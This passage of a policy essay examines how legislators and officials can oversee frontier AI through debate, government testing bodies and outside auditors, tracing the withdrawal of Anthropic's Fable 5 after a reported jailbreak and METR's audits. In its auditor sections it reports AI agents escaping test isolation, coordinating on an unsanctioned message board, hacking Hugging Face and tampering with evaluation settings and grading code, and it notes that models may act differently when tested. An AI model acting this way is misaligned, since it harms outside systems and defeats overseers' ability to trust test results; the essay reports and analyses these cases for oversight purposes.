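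In other respects her task is harder. The researchers knew the right answer to every question, but whether a company should release a model has no such answer, since it depends partly on how much risk people are willing to accept. Michael and colleagues warn that their results might not carry over to political or ethical questions. A debate could still help her with the factual parts of the decision, such as whether the safeguards withstood a particular attack.

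The debaters were also evenly matched. They had read the same story, were allowed to write the same amount and were about equally skilled. In a dispute over a frontier model, the developer usually has more money and may be the only party with all the test results. The Cambridge board's hearings on genetic research were more like the experiments, because scientists on both sides mostly knew the same science.

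Finally, the judges had a strong incentive to find the right answer. Those in the 2023 experiment competed on a leaderboard, and their score depended on the probability they gave to the right answer. Leaving aside a small penalty for long debates, a judge who gave it 90% scored −0.15, and one who gave it 10% scored −3.3. No one scores members of Congress this way, and some of them use hearings to make speeches. A senator who has already promised to support a company may lose votes or donations by changing her mind, however good the critic's evidence is.

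A legislature can control some of these differences. It could give a developer's critics the same test results as the developer and equal time to present them. It could also let people with less at stake than its members judge the facts, as Cambridge did.

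## Government testing of frontier AI models

The judges in most of those experiments depended on debaters who had read a text the judges could not see. A government can reduce this kind of dependence by hiring people to test AI models, so that ministers hear from someone the developer does not employ. Britain, the United States and the European Union have all done this, but their testers have very different powers.

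### Three testing bodies

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier AI models. In the US, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so testing is only part of its job.

| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI | EU AI Office |
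|---|---|---|---|
| Size | More than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding | About $15 million in 2026 | More than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers and economists |
| Access to models | Developers' consent | Developers' consent | Legal right to evaluate |
| Power over releases | None | None | Can restrict or withdraw models and impose fines |

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compares the British and American testing bodies. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in an amount equal to CAISI's yearly budget about every two hours.

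None of the three can match what developers pay. The British institute has advertised research jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, including an allowance on top of civil service pay. The Commission has hired technology specialists on temporary contracts at its standard rates. Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill would let CAISI pay more than normal federal rates.

Even so, Transformer reports that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 model assessments. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined Anthropic and OpenAI in agreeing to give the center unreleased models, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

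The public record makes the British institute look more effective. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and that Anthropic published with its newest Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that the institute found and none that CAISI found. But CAISI may have found problems that it could report only in secret, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments.

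Testers who need a developer's consent have a reason to be tactful, because the developer could give them less time or an unfinished model next time. The most obvious interference with CAISI, though, has come from its own government. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer links the decision partly to officials' dislike of Anthropic. The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, so the institute's findings can quickly reach someone with the power to act on them.

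### The June order

On 2 June, President Donald Trump responded to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify.

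Officials also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government would choose together. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. A president is well qualified to make this kind of compromise between testers who want more time and companies that want to launch. The order also stated that its section on frontier models did not authorise mandatory licences for releasing them.

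### From an Amazon test to a withdrawn model

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, but much stronger safeguards. These include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for dangerous help with hacking. A jailbreak is a method of getting round such safeguards.

On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials that his researchers had found one. The next day the Commerce Department put both models under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

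A lay official had to trust someone at every step between the test and this decision:

1. **Access.** Before the release, the US government, the British institute and private testers had attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials had to trust that Anthropic gave the testers the same safeguards it later released.
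2. **The test.** Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how someone could exploit a flaw. Officials had to trust the researchers' view that this was dangerous and not ordinary help with repairs.
3. **The comparison.** If other models on the market can find the same flaws, withdrawing Fable does little to stop attackers. Anthropic told officials that other models could, but it was also the company with the most to lose.
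4. **The messenger.** Jassy described the finding to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, by phone. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, which gave it a reason not to exaggerate, but it also sells AI models of its own.
5. **The interpreter.** Officials ran Amazon's findings past the NSA and felt they had "proof", a White House official told Cai and Haslett (2026), in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*. The NSA has real expertise in hacking. But it had been pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*.
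6. **The law.** The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, needed lawyers to tell him that export law applied to a model people use over the internet. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". A blog essay from the Harvard Law Review also found export law a strained fit.

Accounts differ on how the matter reached the White House. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy brought it up on a call about something else, which would make it an example of fire-alarm oversight. Cai and Haslett's source said Amazon was answering a request for feedback, which is closer to patrol oversight. If the second account is right, officials deserve some credit for asking.

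### Was the evidence good enough?

The officials had a reasonable argument for acting. Anthropic had said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for the public, and Fable differed only in its safeguards. The officials could reverse a withdrawal but not a successful attack on a bank. They also tried persuasion first. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said they imposed the controls reluctantly after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to act, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

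The evidence was much weaker than the response to it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that people defending a computer system would normally ask (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, so she was not fully independent. Anthropic later tested eight other models, some its own and some its rivals', and all of them, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code as Fable. Anthropic ran this test itself, but other researchers could repeat it.

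Axios reported that at least five other companies called officials about Fable. By Goldman's argument about independent experts, these calls would add little evidence if the companies were repeating what Amazon had found. Officials would have had much better grounds for alarm if each company had tested the model and found a different jailbreak.

Officials also seem to have judged Anthropic by its attitude. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company showed a "lack of seriousness", and that if it had moved to fix the problem or pause access, "this would have never happened". A layperson who can't assess a jailbreak can still notice whether a company takes a warning seriously. But a company may sound dismissive either because it is hiding a danger or because it knows the warning is mistaken.

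A more useful question would have been whether a model already on sale could do the same thing. A person without technical training could ask this, and CAISI could probably have given a first answer within a day or two. It seems to have tested the model only days before the withdrawal, and its head, Chris Fall, had been briefed on what the model could do. Yet Transformer found that CAISI's work had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among advisers and business leaders with influence over the president.

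That struggle came during a long quarrel between the administration and Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or to control autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that the withdrawal was related to the quarrel. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that, without a formal testing process or agreed thresholds, outsiders could not tell whether officials were acting on safety concerns or trying to hurt a company they disliked.

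### How the models came back

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Anthropic restored access the next day. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests from programmers. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

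If this is accurate, the government's own testers at CAISI thought well of the safeguards that officials had considered too weak. But the public heard CAISI's opinion from the company it had assessed.

The withdrawal changed what the experts did. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, technical staff to work alongside government testers, and "a significant compute allocation" for testing. These promises will probably matter more than the new classifier. They could also lead government testers to rely on computing power from a company they are supposed to judge.

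### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose identities it had shared with officials. OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. According to Transformer, CAISI was only peripherally involved in the delay and the approval.

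*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official later told CNBC that the White House does not approve releases. This may be true in a narrow legal sense, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and few companies would have tested whether the request was optional. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the White House had gained real authority over releases without clear formal authority, whereas lay overseers usually have formal authority without real authority.

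Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, criticizes the result in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that the president may sometimes need to restrict a model. He objects to the president doing so in secret, without a statute, court review or a way for Congress to overrule him. The administration could let a friendly company release a model and hold back its rival's, and nobody outside the administration could show that it had applied different standards.

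Officials finished the voluntary framework around the start of August but did not publish it. They discussed it with executives from leading AI companies on 4 August, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). So the companies subject to the framework know more about it than the public does, and several senators had to write to the administration to ask about it.

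The framework reportedly covers only closed American models that are among the best at hacking. It exempts American open-weight models, which, unlike closed ones, anyone can download and run. Open models are usually less capable than the best closed ones, and officials may want to help American developers compete with free Chinese models. But a developer can shut off a closed model within hours, as Anthropic did, and cannot recall copies of an open one. The exemption therefore leaves out the models for which testing before release would matter most if they ever became dangerous enough.

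In October, Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters a lot to Britain because its institute depends on developers' consent, and American rules could stop a developer from giving it. The June controls applied to any user abroad, so as written they covered British testers too.

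The government's disclosures have not answered these questions. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had sued for the framework, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. In September the government released 132 pages of records, which revealed almost nothing about the framework's contents, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. On 30 October it withheld another 30 records in full. Their index lists a seven-page document from 31 July called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", as Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports. The government said it could not usefully separate any part for release.

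Some secrecy is justified here. Developers could train their models to pass published tests, and a detailed hacking test might help criminals. But hackers seem unlikely to benefit from learning which law the framework relies on, how the government chooses trusted partners or how a company can appeal. The court in the case about Garwin's airliner report made a similar distinction between facts and confidential advice. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia told CyberScoop that such restrictions need "clear rules and consistent standards", and asked Congress to write them into law.

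### What the European Commission can demand

The AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand a developer's documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or take the model off the European market. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Commission's AI Office to a dangerous model. The Commission can therefore use both patrols (its own checks) and alarms (warnings from outsiders), rather than choosing between them as Congress did.

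Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that takes in $50 billion a year could pay $1.5 billion, about four times the yearly maximum under Obernolte and Trahan's draft. A developer can also be fined for refusing the Commission access to a model, whereas one that turns down the British institute breaks no law.

The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American draft. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* points out that computing power is "a screen, not a definition of risk", because cheap additional training can make a model more dangerous without pushing it over the threshold. Governments should use computing power to choose which models to test and leave testers to judge which of those are dangerous.

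The Commission has used its new powers cautiously so far. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers think the investigations would fail, because the AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. If they are right, the Commission has much less power over models that developers use only internally than over models on sale.

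### Deciding before the results arrive

Lay overseers can avoid some of the confusion of 12 June by deciding in advance what each test result will lead to. Holden Karnofsky, who has worked on AI policy for years, calls such rules "if-then commitments", meaning that if a test shows X, the developer must do Y.

This lets politicians and testers each do the part they are suited to. Suppose legislators think that leaving a dangerous model on sale for a month is k times as bad as withdrawing a safe one for a month. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, they should want it withdrawn when

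p × k > 1 − p, or p > 1 / (1 + k).

If legislators judge that leaving a dangerous model in use is 9 times as bad as withdrawing a safe one, they should require withdrawal once testers put the chance of danger above 10%. If they judge it 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. Choosing this ratio is a value judgement that needs no knowledge of computer science, while estimating the probability is the testers' job. Testers can rarely give an exact probability, so in practice the rule would name a test result that they agree corresponds roughly to the threshold.

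Deciding early also makes favouritism harder, because nobody yet knows whose model will fail. For example, the White House could have published a rule in May requiring a developer to withdraw its model until it fixed any jailbreak that let the public do something no other model on sale could do. For any other jailbreak, the developer would have had two weeks to fix the problem and could have kept selling the model. CAISI would then have tried Amazon's prompts on other models. If it had got the results that Anthropic reported, Fable would have stayed available while Anthropic trained its new classifier, and nobody would have needed to judge how seriously Amodei was taking the matter.

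Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a way to score jailbreaks that could supply the technical part of such a rule. The score would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Companies are well placed to propose these measures, but someone else should decide which score requires a withdrawal, for the reason Jonathan King gave the Cambridge council when scientists wrote their own safety guidelines.

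### Acting on incomplete evidence

The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act before the evidence is clear may impose rules that prove useless or harmful. If they wait for strong evidence, a new AI ability may arrive too suddenly for them to prepare.

A rule fixed in advance lets overseers match the response to the strength of the evidence, though it doesn't remove this dilemma. Weak evidence might justify a two-day pause while CAISI repeats a test, since a short pause does little harm, but it would be a poor reason for a permanent ban. On 12 June officials imposed controls with no end date, and both models were unavailable to most users for more than two weeks. Developers should have to meet a stricter standard before publishing an open-weight model, because they can't reverse the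 release.

Such rules can fail in several ways. Tests can miss dangers, and a clean result is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose testers make 3,000 independent attempts to jailbreak a model and all of them fail. At the usual 95% confidence level, attempts like these could still succeed as often as once in 1,000. If criminals made a million such attempts, about 1,000 might work. Anthropic watches for successful attacks so that it can stop them quickly, which helps, but a government that relies only on tests before release would miss them. Models may also behave differently when they can recognise a test.

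People can also reinterpret a threshold once they know the result. In June, Anthropic and the White House disagreed partly about what should count as a serious jailbreak. Ramkumar's sources expected similar confusion over the framework's definition of state-of-the-art hacking ability. To limit reinterpretation, legislators could name the body that interprets the threshold, require it to publish its reasons, and let it change the threshold only for future models.

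Another weakness of the rule imagined above is that it compares each model with those already on sale. If every new model were 5% more dangerous than the last, none would stand out, but after 20 releases the newest would be about 2.7 times as dangerous as the original. Legislators should therefore also set a limit that doesn't depend on what competitors release.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. This is a serious problem for any rule that applies only when testers find something, because the rule will seem to work best when testers can detect the least. Legislators could instead require a developer to hold back a model, or restrict its use, whenever testers cannot establish that it stays below the limit. As in Cambridge, those who want to go ahead would then have to show that doing so is safe. This would delay some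 harmless models, and the legislators who chose k would again have to decide how many delays to accept.

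## Outside auditors of AI companies

Government testers mostly examine a model shortly before its release. An outside auditor can look at much more of a developer's work, provided the developer lets it in. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, whose name stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, has examined several kinds of evidence:

- **Models.** It measures how long and difficult a task they can complete.
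- **Training records.** In 2026 it saw Anthropic's internal data on the computing power used for training.
- **Internal use.** For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it assessed the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.
- **Safety claims.** Anthropic gave it an unredacted report on whether one of its models might sabotage the company's work, and METR (2026) judged whether the evidence was adequate and clearly presented.

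A legislator who relies on an auditor has to worry about the auditor's conduct as well as the AI company's. Because she doesn't know what the auditor checked, it could skip work or soften its findings to keep a client. But she may be able to change what the auditor gains from reporting truthfully.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence for this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, highly polluting plants there had to submit a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator could close a plant, cut off its electricity or disqualify a dishonest auditor. Even so, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were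 evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely reviewed them.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, they changed four things:

1. A lottery assigned each plant an auditor, which the plant had to use.
2. The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever it reported.
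3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, often placing them just below it. The new system cut such false reports by 80%. Plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them.

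In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so the regulator did not have to find more honest people. A reputation for leniency had brought firms customers under the old system, but it could not do so under the new one, which assigned auditors by lottery. Cheating also became risky. If an auditor invented ten readings, there was an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) that a college would check at least one of them.

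Officials could have ordered all of this without knowing any chemistry, since the colleges supplied the technical skill. However, the four changes came as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. Repeat visits alone, for example, would do little if plants could still hire the most lenient auditor.

AI audits would be harder to check this way. Two teams can measure the same chimney with the same instruments and compare the result with a legal limit, but AI has few agreed measurements and hardly any legal limits. An overseer could still pay a second team to repeat a randomly chosen fifth of an auditor's tests on the same version of a model. The lottery and the central pool don't depend on measurements.

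### METR at Anthropic

METR's relationship with Anthropic is in some ways better than the old system in Gujarat. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for its largest assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models. METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic's February risk report in May 2026, writing that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with too few people and poorly framed questions. Anthropic still invited METR back after this criticism.

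An auditor can depend on a company for access as well as for fees. Anthropic did not have to give METR access. METR cannot do this work without access, so a company can punish it by withholding access.

The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the work of about two and a half full-time staff. The assessors interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal test scores, computing power and staff numbers. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

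METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. One index of test scores was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

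The finding mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for accelerating research. In August the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to distinguish that from 2, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

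METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed, so it didn't concede METR's point about the July models. METR may have influenced the timing, but Anthropic's own forecasts could have led it to the same announcement.

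This is an imperfect test of METR's independence, because Anthropic was about to sell shares and investors may like to hear that its research is accelerating. The May review is better evidence because it had no such appeal to investors.

### Who gets to read the evidence

The public can check little of this. The terms of the work let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and let METR say whether it had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, so a lay reader can at least see where the gaps are. For instance, Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR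 found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. Pip White, the company's head in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White said in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026) that the missing material could help other developers go faster, and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

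Anthropic's reason deserves some weight. If the danger is that AI research is moving too fast, publishing a guide to speeding it up would make things worse. But this is an argument against publication, and Byrne (2026) asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December, in a reply also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. Commons committees can formally demand documents but have little practical power to punish a refusal, especially by a foreign company. Congress has more power over an American company, and Mowshowitz supports a proposal that it subpoena Anthropic.

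### After the Hugging Face break-in

An auditor can also investigate after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

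According to OpenAI, five AI agents also ran commands on its own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. This creates a new problem for auditors, who may now have to confirm that AI agents haven't tampered with a test before trusting its results.

METR could explain what happened, but punishment was up to lay officials, who mostly asked questions within their competence. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Britain's AI minister to ask what incidents companies had to report and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

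The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. The commission wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards, CBS News reported, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. Its lawyers may not know whether a model is dangerous, but they have long experience comparing what a company told customers with what its documents show. Unlike METR, they can also compel a company to hand over those documents.

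California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Judges and juries often decide what a defendant should have foreseen, and they can hear experts from both sides. But they will have difficulty getting the evidence. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) explains that a party in such cases must show why it needs access to a system, but can't show this without access. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of 24 disputes over the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence. Yet when a court did allow access to a similar program, an audit found a design choice that overstated the likelihood of guilt.

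A published audit could help claimants out of this trap by giving them something specific to ask about. But it could also make developers more reluctant to invite auditors, much as Nixon might not have commissioned a review that he knew Congress would read. Making audits compulsory would deal with this problem.

### The White House deadlines

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

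In December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the accord's first deadlines. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance.

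A layperson can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor by the December 31 deadline. But the auditor has no deadline for finishing, and there is no penalty for missing the dates (Faisal 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The companies also hire their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did under the old system. The task force could improve on this cheaply by asking the six companies to pay into a common fund and choosing their auditors at random from an approved list.

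### State laws and whistleblowers

California and New York have passed laws with penalties, but neither law requires an outside audit. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2025 that legislators in New York and Illinois were considering bills with yearly audits. New York dropped the audits from its final law, the RAISE Act.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers above the same computing and revenue thresholds as Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must also disclose how much they used outside evaluators. As in the draft bill, they must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24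 hours in emergencies. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar disclosure rules but requires incident reports within 72 hours. It also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. Either a loss of control must cause death or injury, or a model must deceive its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face attack would qualify, although most people would expect a developer to report 700 AI agents hacking another company. Legislators could fix this with a plainer rule, such as requiring developers to report any unauthorised access by an AI agent to someone else's computers.

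SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. If employees who work on critical safety risks warn the authorities of a serious danger to the public, the developer may not punish them for it. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. An engineer outside the safety team gets less protection, even though engineers may be the first to notice a skipped test. The RAISE Act has no equivalent protection for whistleblowers.

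Employees can tell an auditor what the company didn't show it, and they are useful to legislators too. On 13 October, former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told Byrne's committee why they had left over safety concerns (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Members immediately put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, so they heard both sides within hours without needing to know in advance what to ask.

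The arrangements differ most in who controls the auditor and what happens after a bad finding:

| | Who chooses the auditor and can drop it | Who pays | Who sees the full findings | What follows from a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Plant and regulator | Fines or closure, but auditors hid many violations |
| Gujarat, new system | A lottery | Central pool | Plant and regulator | Fines or closure |
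| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Anthropic, by granting or refusing access | METR, apart from free use of models | Anthropic and METR | Bad publicity |
| White House accord | The company | The company | Not specified in the deadlines | No set penalty |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No auditor required | – | – | Fines for breaking disclosure rules, up to $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York |

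Anthropic already had a way to let someone other than its managers choose an auditor. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August risk report but had not. The trustees wouldn't have needed to understand the report to request a review.

### Cost, secrecy and the shortage of auditors

Cost is a weak objection to outside audits of the largest developers. METR's assessment took about 28 weeks of one person's work, which would come to $280,000 at a generous $10,000 a week. Anthropic took in that much revenue in a little over two minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Senior researchers' time is more valuable, and delaying a launch for an audit could cost far more. The expense would be much harder on small developers, which is a good reason to exempt them unless their models are unusually dangerous.

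Secrecy is a more serious problem. Every additional reader of a full report could leak it, and a parliamentary committee has many members and staff. But readers don't all need the same access. Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another. Byrne's committee could ask Britain's AI Security Institute to read the redacted passages and report whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions and whether Anthropic removed anything merely because it was embarrassing. Members would learn most of what they need without seeing any research techniques. Anthropic would still have to agree, unless Parliament gave the institute a right to the documents.

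The shortage of independent experts may be the hardest problem to solve. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it also helps the British institute and the European AI Office. If they all rely on METR's methods, they may repeat the same mistake while appearing to confirm one another. People also move between government and AI companies. Onwurah complained in her letter that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the British prime minister, had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing a public agency that funds AI research.

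A lottery needs several competent auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but probably only a handful of organisations could do what METR did at Anthropic. Steady demand would attract more, and governments could pay to train auditors, though this would take years.

Overseers can save scarce experts for work that needs them. Accountants can check computing bills and confirm from dated records that a test took place. Lawyers can compare a company's public safety report with its private one. METR's staff had to understand AI research to estimate how fast it was accelerating, but anyone with both versions of the August report could have seen that Anthropic was less certain in private.
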